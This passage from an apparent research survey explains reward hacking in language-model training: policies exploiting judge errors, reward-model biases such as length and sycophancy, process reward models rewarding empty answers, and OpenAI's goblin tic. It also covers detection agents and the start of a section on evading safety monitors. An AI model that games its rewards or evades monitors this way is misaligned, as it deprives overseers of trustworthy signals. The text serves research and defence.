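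The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never writes such answers on its own, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with degenerate ones. They made three versions of the policy, and each family made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This changed how often the policy produced a trigger without changing how often a judge accepted it. They then sampled 4,000 answers from each version on each set of problems to measure how often each trigger actually appeared.

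Each run trained a policy for 300 steps of GRPO with the judge as the only reward. Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, two difficulty levels and the three policies, nine used the other three judges on hard problems, and three used a policy with no planted answers. A family counted as exploited if its rate of wrong but accepted answers rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

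Policies exploited an error in 12 of the runs. The first error they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six and the highest frequency in two. In five of those runs, it had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest frequency.

Lyu and colleagues also measured how well each score separates the errors that policies exploited from those they did not. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, the AUROC was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the acceptance rate and 0.847 for frequency. The acceptance rate alone does nearly as well as exposure, probably because it rules out the many families that a judge almost always rejects. Frequency matters more for choosing among the families that the judge accepts.

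A judge's ordinary accuracy did not help predict whether policies would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. They exploited another judge, which was 93.3% accurate, in one run out of three. The more accurate judge accepted a stray symbol as the answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other judge.

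In ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues tested forecasts, recorded before training, of which error the policy would exploit first. In six of them, including runs A and B, they planted only two families of errors, choosing each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different forecasts. The forecast based on exposure was correct in all six. In the other four, they repeated an earlier run with a rule blocking one family. The forecast based on exposure was correct in three of these, and the forecast based on the acceptance rate was correct in none.

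Exposure also gave a rough estimate of when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. By then, the family exploited first in each run had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers. In all six runs with two planted families, exploitation began earlier than the central forecast, at about two thirds of the predicted step, but within the range that Lyu and colleagues had recorded.

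### Why the policy needed hard problems

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The arithmetic of GRPO largely explains this. If a share q of a group of eight answers passes, each passing answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

This value is 1.6 when two of the eight pass and 0.7 when five pass. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted degenerate answer therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones.

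Degenerate answers that the judge rejects also count, because training pushes them down. If the judge accepts a trigger with probability a, the trigger's average advantage is proportional to

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

For the claim of an advanced method, a is 0.61. The result is +0.94 on hard problems, where q = 0.22, and −0.06 on easy ones, where q = 0.64. An ordinary attempt at an easy problem passes slightly more often than the trick does, so the policy gains nothing from the trick there. In a secondary analysis, Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by the trigger's frequency, and the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

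An easy task does not always keep a model from exploiting a proxy reward. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a 1-billion-parameter model wrote short texts under stated constraints and earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps when the task was almost impossible, after 47 when the model could already do it perfectly, and after up to 77 when the model could improve at it gradually.

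The two results differ because the errors are rewarded differently. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a degenerate answer can get at most the same passing reward as a correct one. The word "silver" added a bonus to the task reward, so when every answer already met the constraints, the bonus was the only way left to increase the reward. Easy prompts seem to protect against an error only if exploiting it replaces good work rather than adding to it.

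### Why a different error can take over later

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it forecasts only the first error. As that error spreads, the share of answers that pass rises towards the trigger's acceptance rate. The formula above then favours only triggers that the judge accepts even more often.

The claim of an advanced method has an acceptance rate of 61% and the promise of a proof has a rate of 90%, so the promise has the advantage once the claim fills the groups. Lyu and colleagues ran this pair twice. In one run, the policy began to exploit the claim at step 50 and the promise at step 70, and the promise had replaced the claim by step 300. In the other (run A in the table), the policy had stopped writing promises of proof before they could benefit, and the claim stayed. In six runs in the study, one exploit later replaced another, and the replacement had the higher acceptance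 rate each time.

Blocking only the leading error has limited benefit for a developer. In two of the runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked a family of errors, they blocked the one the policy had originally exploited. The policy then exploited another, only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run.

### What planting the errors leaves open

Before fine-tuning, 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers belonged to any of the 14 families. Even if a judge accepted all of them, their combined exposure would be about 0.03 answers per step. In the main runs, the error the policy exploited first never had a starting exposure below 1.92. In the three runs without planted answers, the policy exploited no errors in 300 steps, even though these runs used the most vulnerable judge. If the relation between exposure and onset held at exposures this low, which nobody has checked, exploitation would take more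 than 10,000 steps to begin.

The experiments therefore show which error a policy will exploit once it can exploit several, but not how it first finds them. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, similarly found that Qwen models learned to exploit flawed coding tests very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for flaws. Policies do sometimes find exploits without such help, as in the run described earlier that collapsed into a stock opening phrase.

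Some of Prime Intellect's runs suggest that a rare trigger can still be dangerous. Prime Intellect asked the same small model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded a single word in each run. "Copper" appeared in 0.31% of stories at the start and in half of them after 45 steps. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 47.7% after 100 steps. At 128 stories per step, the initial exposures were about 0.4 and 0.2 stories containing the word per step, far below Lyu and colleagues' figure of 1.92. But Prime Intellect's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 100 times theirs. The 1.92 figure therefore applies to one training setup, and other developers can't use it as a safety limit.

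The relation between exposure and timing doesn't hold here either. "Forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper" at the start, but reached half of the stories only about four times as fast. These measurements are rough for the rarest words, because a frequency of 0.16% may come from a single occurrence in several hundred stories.

Other training choices also affect how soon a policy comes to rely on a loophole. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Policies that exploited a loophole more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half of their answers exploited it. Sampling more answers per prompt or putting easy problems first could make policies reach that point sooner. Deng and colleagues suggest that putting easy problems first has this effect because it leaves until the end the hard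 problems, where correct answers compete little with exploits.

One simulator stores, for each prompt, the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and any other response. It is fitted to a few real runs to estimate how a reward for an answer to one prompt changes these probabilities for all the others. After fitting to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it was used to forecast when exploitation would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training plans. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five actual runs of the same plan.

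The simulator also ranks prompts by how much an exploit on each one encourages exploits elsewhere. In one environment, programs with ordinary mistakes that happened to pass the visible examples were fairly common. Programs that listed the expected outputs were rarer, but that behaviour came to dominate training. This fits the earlier point about errors that carry over, since listing the outputs works on any problem with visible examples. The method needs reference runs in which someone has already recognized the exploit, so it can't forecast one that nobody has seen.

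### Biases that accompany good answers

Many of the biases in AI judges favour features of real answers, such as a polite closing, so a policy can exploit them while still doing the task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied these biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a test environment called CHERRL. One judge scores an answer against a rubric, a list of grading criteria. A second judge checks for one chosen feature and adds half a point if it finds it. The policy trains on the sum, while the experimenters can track the two scores separately.

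Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for answering medical questions. On each dataset, they added a bonus to the clean score for one of four features: certain words, a kindly tone, self-praise or a fixed format. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the bonus had made the total score differ noticeably from the clean score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

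| Task | Bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Kindly tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures whether the biased feature is more common in good answers or bad ones. It is the odds of finding the feature in an answer that does the task well, divided by the odds of finding it in one that doesn't. If 20% of good answers and 32% of bad ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio is 0.53. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began, and counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5.

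In the table, biases with lower ratios generally took longer to exploit. This is likely because training for good answers also makes the features that accompany them more common, which is the reasoning behind conditional advantage. But the arithmetic experiments used conditional advantage to predict how training would end, not when exploitation would begin.

The evidence for the odds ratio is weaker than it looks in the table. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with a smaller and a larger bonus, and report that the pattern held each time. But in their figures for both repeats on medical questions, the format bias had a higher odds ratio than the word bias, and its exploitation began much later (step 316 against 133, and 262 against 70). The ratio also does not account for how common a feature is. Wang and colleagues think rarity explains why the policy did not exploit the bias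 in two settings, where it favoured a kindly tone in instruction tasks and a fixed format in medical answers.

Once exploitation began, its speed seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When told to include each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, tone and self-praise, but 66% of the time for the format. In training, the format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. The other features spread to at least another 40% of answers within 100 steps.

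The late-starting biases did more harm than some that started earlier. On a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bias, and 36.1 after training in which it learned self-praise.

### Finding the onset in training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in a run's logs. It is given the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the clean score or the bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones and proposes a feature that may have been earning undeserved reward. It then measures how common the feature is at various steps, narrows the search to where the feature starts to become more common, and reports a step with supporting evidence.

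The better version found exploitation in all six runs. Its estimates of the onset were off by 4 to 16 steps in five runs and by 82 in the format run, where the change was so gradual that the reference onset was itself uncertain by 142 steps. Four versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also found all six without the specialized tools, but their errors were larger overall. Two simpler monitors, which judged a fixed sample of steps one at a time, each missed three runs. A search by the specialized agent cost about five cents.

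The agent works on finished logs, so in these tests it worked out when exploitation had happened and didn't forecast it. All six runs contained exploitation, so the agent's false alarm rate on clean runs is unknown. Developers would need to know that rate before letting the agent stop a training run.

### Policies that can explain a loophole before they use it

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a warning in the policy itself. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. At intervals, they showed the policy a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed a complete set. They asked it whether each program was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept the program, and how the program could pass without solving the problem. Two other language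 models graded the replies, and the score was the share of programs on which the policy did well on all three questions.

The abilities appeared in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. The policy's rate of exploitation reached a sustained 25% at about step 164, about 40 steps after the combined score passed 0.35. The score also helped predict later exploitation beyond what the current rate showed. Among checkpoints where the policy was exploiting a loophole in fewer than 5% of its answers, those with high scores had a rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. Part of this difference may arise because the high-scoring checkpoints come from later in training, when exploitation was about to rise anyway.

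Beigi and colleagues tested the link further by changing the reward of a policy that had already learned to exploit the tests. When they closed two loopholes, the policy moved to the third, and its ability to explain that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of it. When they switched to the complete tests, exploitation fell from 40% to 3% of answers while the score stayed near 0.73. After they restored the flawed tests, exploitation rose to 25% within 22 steps. They see this as a sign that the underlying ability had survived. But the policy was still exploiting a loophole in 3% of its answers, and that much exposure could by itself explain the quick return.

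The order of events is fairly convincing for this one coding setup. The score is less reliable as an alarm, because it stayed high in a policy that had nearly stopped exploiting the tests. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the study's highest score, 0.82, and an exploitation rate of 48%, while the main Qwen model scored 0.78 and reached 65%. Being able to explain a loophole may be necessary for some kinds of exploitation, but it doesn't determine how often a policy will use the loophole.

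### Hits, misses and false alarms

Lyu and colleagues' data allow a rough test of exposure as an alarm. If a developer working with hard problems had raised the alarm whenever some error's exposure reached 1.92, it would have sounded for 13 of the 21 main runs with planted answers. The policy later exploited an error in 12 of these 13 runs and in none of the other eight.

That result is biased in the alarm's favor, because 1.92 was the lowest exposure of any error that a policy exploited in the main runs. The level came from runs with the first four judges, so runs with the other three are a fairer test. The alarm would have sounded for six of those nine runs, with five hits, one false alarm and no misses.

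On easy problems, some errors had exposures of up to 9.4 but no policy exploited them, so every alarm would have been false. The forecast must therefore use both exposure and the share of ordinary answers that pass. It also failed once on hard problems, in a run with a blocked family. The error with the highest exposure was accepted 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the policy's answers in general, so it offered almost no advantage.

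The developer would have learned much less from knowing that a judge's errors are predictable. Policies exploited 14 of the 462 combinations of run and family in the 33 main runs with planted answers. To forecast which ones, an auditor needs the acceptance rate for the wording the policy uses, which could differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points. The auditor also has to measure how often the trigger occurs in the prompts chosen for training. Even then, a larger policy may find errors that aren't on the auditor's list.

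Rare triggers are the hardest to measure. If a trigger is absent from 4,000 sampled answers, its exposure in these experiments is at most about 0.19 per step, with 95% confidence. That was low enough to avoid exploitation for 300 steps with a small learning rate, but the policy came to exploit "Tuesday" from about the same level.

EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model produces exploits that are too rare to sample directly. They trained a copy of the model to write exploits and started the original model's answers with the first words of the copy's reasoning. They then corrected the count of exploits for how unlikely the original model was to produce those words itself. Early in training, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low, but their trend over the first few checkpoints predicted which exploits would become common, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. However, the experiment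 used ordinary fine-tuning on examples of exploits, and the prediction task was mostly to tell a model trained on exploits from models that weren't, which EleutherAI considers too easy.

The estimates were too low because the copy reasoned about exploiting the tests, while most of the original model's early exploits did not start from such reasoning. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits came from reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". In those cases, the model was trying to solve the problem and wrote code that happened to pass a flawed test.

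## Length, flattery and goblins: biases of learned reward models

Experimenters planted most of the errors described so far. Reward models trained on human preferences develop predictable errors on their own, and policies trained on those models have exploited several of these errors.

### How a reward model comes to like the wrong thing

Developers fit a reward model by adjusting its weights to minimize the average of −log P over all pairs of replies, where P is the probability that the formula given earlier assigns to the annotator's choice. This loss depends only on how well the difference in scores predicts the choice, so the model learns to give higher scores for any feature that helps predict it, whether or not people care about that feature.

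Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate reply and are indifferent to lists. Suppose also that when only one of two replies contains a list, that reply is the more accurate one 65.5% of the time, which is how often annotators picked the formatted reply in the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined. A reward model that judged accuracy perfectly would give no bonus for a list, while one that could detect only the list would minimize its loss by adding ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points. Real reward models fall somewhere in between, and the worse they judge accuracy, the larger the bonus. The bonus is a reasonable guess for replies like those in the training data, but it becomes an error when a policy adds a list without making the reply more accurate.

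Even slight preferences can have large effects on a policy. In the same data, annotators picked the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time, which would justify a bonus of only 0.18 points. Under the exact solution given earlier, with a KL penalty of strength 0.04, that bonus multiplies the odds of jargon by about 80, so a policy that used jargon in 20% of its replies would use it in 95%. GRPO can also magnify small biases, because it usually divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If eight replies are equally good and four contain a feature worth 0.01 points, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, just as if a verifier had passed four and failed four. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues for this reason that developers should also test whether a reward model gives equally good replies equal scores. The best models agree with 94% of the annotated choices on the benchmark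 RewardBench, but that figure measures only how well they separate good replies from bad ones.

A reward model can reach a low training loss and still rely on such shortcuts. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), reward models memorize the training pairs that violate a simple rule, such as "the longer reply is better", but still apply the rule to unfamiliar replies. Other biases may come from the language models that developers build reward models from, rather than from the preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten open reward models and traced their differences on several dimensions of human value to the underlying language models.

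### Length

Length was the first of these biases that researchers measured in detail. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies with three reward models. One had learned from people's choices between long answers to questions (WebGPT), another from upvotes on technical forums (Stack), and the third from dialogues in which a language model was prompted to write a better and a worse reply (RLCD).

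To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted replies into 20-token length groups and compared the trained policy's average reward with the starting policy's within each group. The part of the total gain not explained by these within-group differences came from the shift to longer replies.

| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred reply was longer | 55.7% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
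| Mean length before training (tokens) | 100 | 59 | 203 |
| Mean length after training (tokens) | 230 | 94 | 257 |
| Share of the reward gain due to length | 98% | 73% | 47% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 63% | 58% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 64% | 59% |

The share is probably lower for Stack because the starting policy's answers were already close to the length limit. For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to replies of a chosen length. When language models standing in for human annotators compared the trained policy's replies with the starting policy's, the trained policy won about as often with the formula as with the learned reward models.

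The extra length was not necessarily worthless. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight replies from the starting policy produced longer text than training on the formula did, but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its replies with repetition, so the replies had to become more descriptive. A reward model that favours length may therefore improve a policy at first, just as the keyword "Certainly" brought some correct arithmetic with it.

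The reward models' scores depended on length far more than the annotators' choices did. On WebGPT, people chose the longer reply only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the correlation between length and reward among replies to the same prompt was 0.72. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the score difference for each training pair. It stayed near zero for most pairs, so the model had learned little from them. The model became confident mostly on pairs where annotators had preferred the longer reply. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer reply higher, so its largest errors were predictable from a word count.

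Removing the imbalance from the data had mixed results. On Stack, a reward model trained on balanced data led to shorter answers, which won 57% of comparisons against answers from the usual training. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing, so the original model had apparently learned little besides length.

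### What remains in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for biases concerning length, confidence, answer order, agreement with the user and the style of particular language models. Four of the reward models were recent and near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the fifth was from 2023 and built on the language model DeBERTa.

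The length test paired each wrong solution to a school mathematics problem with a right one, either in its original form or rewritten to be nearly three times as long. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right solution. The last column gives the result for long solutions after a correction explained below.

| Reward model | Original right solution | Long right solution | Long, after correction |
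|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

On mathematics problems, the oldest model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones and gave the longer text a higher score. The newer models could, but they penalized long solutions. Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the preference for length. On RewardBench 2, however, all five models gave higher scores to longer replies, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61, possibly because longer replies there tend to be better. An auditor who measured only that correlation would expect a policy to gain by padding its answers, but the newer models would give padded mathematics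 solutions lower scores.

The bias toward confidence was more consistent. When a right answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. Hedging a wrong answer should raise its score, but it usually lowered it. On multiple-choice mathematics, the four newer models scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher at most 5.6% of the time. *HARVE* (2026) reports a similar weakness in other reward models. Eight open models scored a good reply above one designed to exploit them in 68 to 84% of pairs. When the exploit removed hedges, however, one model scored the good reply higher in only 21% of pairs and another in 40%. A policy can easily exploit this error by sounding more certain.

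A policy has less direct control over answer order, because the user's prompt lists the options. DeBERTa's accuracy on mathematics changed by 37 points depending on whether the right option came first or last. On questions it can't solve, a policy could learn to choose the option in whichever position the reward model scores higher.

To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question. They kept only questions that the reward model had got right without the suggestion. When the suggested answer was wrong, the models still scored agreeing with the user higher 24 to 63% of the time. DeBERTa had the highest rate, but AllenAI's much newer model reached 58%.

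To test for style bias, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each of 4,800 replies was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reply's reward. The correlations were mostly weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher rewards to text more typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. The test didn't control for quality, so some of this effect may reflect better replies.

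### Removing a bias that lies along one direction

A reward model turns a prompt and reply into a list of numbers h, its final-layer activations, and usually computes the score as a weighted sum of them, w·h. Fein and colleagues looked for biases that correspond to a single direction in the space of these activations. For length, they averaged the activations for long right solutions, subtracted the average for short ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction p. They then replaced h with

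h′ = h − (p·h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. With a weighted sum, this changes the score by −(p·h)(w·p), so two replies that differ only along p now get the same score. The method requires no retraining and only a modest set of contrasting examples.

As a separate test, they trained a simple classifier on the activations to distinguish, for example, long replies from short ones. They then removed the direction it had found and trained a second classifier. For length, confidence and answer order, the first classifier usually did well and the second did little better than chance, so each of these biases seems to lie largely along one direction. The main exception was length in the smallest Skywork model, where the second classifier still had an AUROC of 0.77.

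Removing these directions reduced the biases. In every model, the average penalty for hedging a right answer fell from between 9 and 31 points to within 4 points of zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. Fein and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa. The newer models chose about as well as before, so the length bias had apparently done little harm at this level of selection.

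Agreement with the user was harder to remove, because the same direction seems to represent agreeing with a user whether the user is right or wrong. On one set of questions, removing the direction lowered a Skywork model's rate of siding with a mistaken user from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, its rate of accepting a user's correct suggestion fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. The same treatment made AllenAI's model agree with mistaken users more often on mathematics.

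Fein and colleagues also class model-specific style as a bias that no single direction captures, but their figures support this less clearly. The first classifier for style had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.85. After they removed one direction, the second classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as close to chance as for length.

They didn't train any policies on the corrected reward models. Best-of-64 selection applies far less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning, which might exploit a bias that the correction didn't address. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias shifts optimization pressure to other biases.

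### Reward models that grade each step

Some developers hope to avoid such biases by using process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole reply. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) first tested two of these models, Skywork's and Qwen's, by editing solutions. Rewording a solution while keeping its mathematics changed the score by only 0.01 or 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models showed almost no stylistic bias on this test.

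They then trained a small policy with GRPO on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using only the process reward. With a Skywork model as the reward model, the mean reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, they had its solutions to the following year's problems reworded, then scored them again.

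| Solutions | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had added 0.395 points, and rewording removed 0.169 of them, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that 43% to style and the other 57% to content. But better mathematics can't account for most of the 57%, since accuracy stayed close to zero during training. That share more likely came from features that rewording preserves, such as elaborate steps that look like progress.

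The editing test had not revealed this. One likely reason is that it covered ordinary solutions, while the policy had moved to wording that suited the reward model. Another is that Tiwari and colleagues ran the editing test on a Skywork model with 7 billion parameters but trained the policy against one with 1.5 billion. The smaller model was easier to fool. When they searched for 100 tokens to append to flawed solutions to raise its score, its mean score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, while the larger model's never exceeded 0.35. The results therefore don't show how much a policy trained against the larger model, which passed the editing test, would have gained from style.

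The same search failed on Qwen's process reward model, where the added tokens lowered the scores. A policy trained on that model still reached a perfect reward within 100 training steps, with an accuracy of zero. It answered every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The reward model is designed to detect mistaken steps, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution. A reply with no mathematics has no mistaken step, so it receives a perfect score. Editing solutions and searching for tokens to add could not reveal this error, because both methods started from complete attempts.

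### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case from a widely used product, in which ChatGPT's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52%.

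The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where the creatures appeared. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely to yield a mention as any other. The instruction to be playful could explain some of this, but it couldn't easily explain why the word was becoming more common from one model to the next.

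OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task, and to check how each reward had scored them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields this percentage is 21, with 16 in favour. If the words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, a result of 16 or more out of 21 would occur about 1.3% of the time.

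The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the model also began to mention creatures more often without them. OpenAI tracked both settings during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concludes that the habit had spread from the Nerdy setting to the other. Training on the model's own outputs then probably helped to preserve the habit. Developers reuse some outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate text, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

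OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions. Withdrawing a faulty reward does not undo what a policy has already learned from it, and later models may still learn the same behaviour from that policy's text.

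### Whether an earlier audit would have found the word

OpenAI's comparison tested for predictable reward error, using the presence of a creature word as the predictor, but OpenAI ran it after the policy had exploited the error and users had noticed. The comparison also doesn't show whether the word itself raised the reward. Outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to favour. Scoring pairs of replies that differ only in the creature would have distinguished these explanations. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a model fitted to preference comparisons or from an AI judge with instructions, but the test works the same way for either.

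An audit based on a checklist would almost certainly have missed the goblins, because nobody would have thought to list them. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

Open-ended searches can find stranger biases. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose features from scored replies, then tested them by rewriting replies, much as He and colleagues did. The search kept and varied the features that raised the reward model's scores but that an AI judge did not favor. In a leading reward model, it found a preference for triple spaces between words, for ending with "Hope this helps!" and for invented quotations from officials. The idea of triple spaces came from a single sampled reply that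 contained a typo.

That search could easily have missed the goblins. The reward model's preferences depended on the subject of the prompt, so an auditor would have had to use the Nerdy instructions, and some of the sampled replies would have had to mention goblins. If one Nerdy reply in a thousand did, a sample of 300 would have had about a one in four chance of including any, and the language model would still have had to identify the pattern.

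An auditor could instead test every word. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) has reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word reply to a question such as what the greatest thing ever is. But a word's score as a complete answer may be a poor guide to its effect inside a metaphor. A more relevant test would compare replies to the same prompt with and without each word, as OpenAI did for two words. Suppose there are 50,000 words, and "goblin" raises the score by a fifth of a standard deviation. Testing that many words calls for a strict significance threshold, about one in a million, so the auditor would need roughly 600 replies containing "goblin" for an even chance of detecting the effect. If one reply in a thousand contains the word, that requires about 600,000 replies. This is far too many for people to label, but finding the words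 a reward favours requires only the reward's own scores, which reinforcement learning already produces in large numbers.

The resulting list would probably have been long, because a reward for playfulness ought to favour many playful words. Finding these words would have been easier than deciding which were errors. Wang and colleagues count a feature as a bias only if their judge prefers replies without it, and a judge of Nerdy replies might have liked the goblins. OpenAI writes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. The problem was repetition across thousands of conversations, which cannot be measured by scoring replies one at a time. To catch it, someone has to count words in the policy's outputs during training and decide how large an increase is too large. OpenAI had such a count after GPT-5.1, and writes that the prevalence of goblins "did not look especially alarming" at the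 time.

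## Evasion of classifiers and monitors

A policy exploits a reward model because training pushes it towards high scores. Most safety classifiers and monitors flag harmful prompts, replies or actions instead of giving a reward, so their dangerous error is a missed detection. Getting something harmful past them is called evasion, and it doesn't require any training, because a person can keep trying requests until one isn't flagged. Training also produces evasion if developers penalize a model each time a monitor catches it, and so does selection if they train many models and keep those that pass.

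Suppose developers screen a group of models with a monitor that catches 90 of the 100 that misbehave. If the misses are random, a second screening will catch about nine of the remaining ten. If the monitor misses exactly the models that misbehave without writing about it, the same ten will pass every repeat screening.

Exposure matters less to a person trying to evade a classifier or monitor than it did to the policies whose judges accepted degenerate answers, because a person can invent an input that no model would write and may need it to work only once.

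### Spam filters

Spammers evaded classifiers long before language models existed. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which in effect gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer knows the weights and can change words, but each change has a cost, since a heavily edited advertisement sells less.

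Suppose a message is 3 points over the threshold. Adding an innocent word lowers the total by half a point and costs the spammer 1 unit, while replacing a sales term lowers it by 2 points and costs 3 units. Adding six innocent words would remove the 3 points at a cost of 6. Replacing one sales term and adding two innocent words would remove them at a cost of 5, so the spammer chooses that combination. Anyone who knows the weights and the costs can predict which messages will get through.

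The filter's owner can do the same calculation. Dalvi and colleagues worked out which altered messages such a spammer would send, and had the filter treat a message as suspicious if it looked like an altered version of typical spam. In their experiments, this filter did much better against the spammer than the ordinary one. But they assumed the spammer was still optimizing against the old filter, and a spammer who learned about the new one could repeat the calculation against it.

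### Features or bugs

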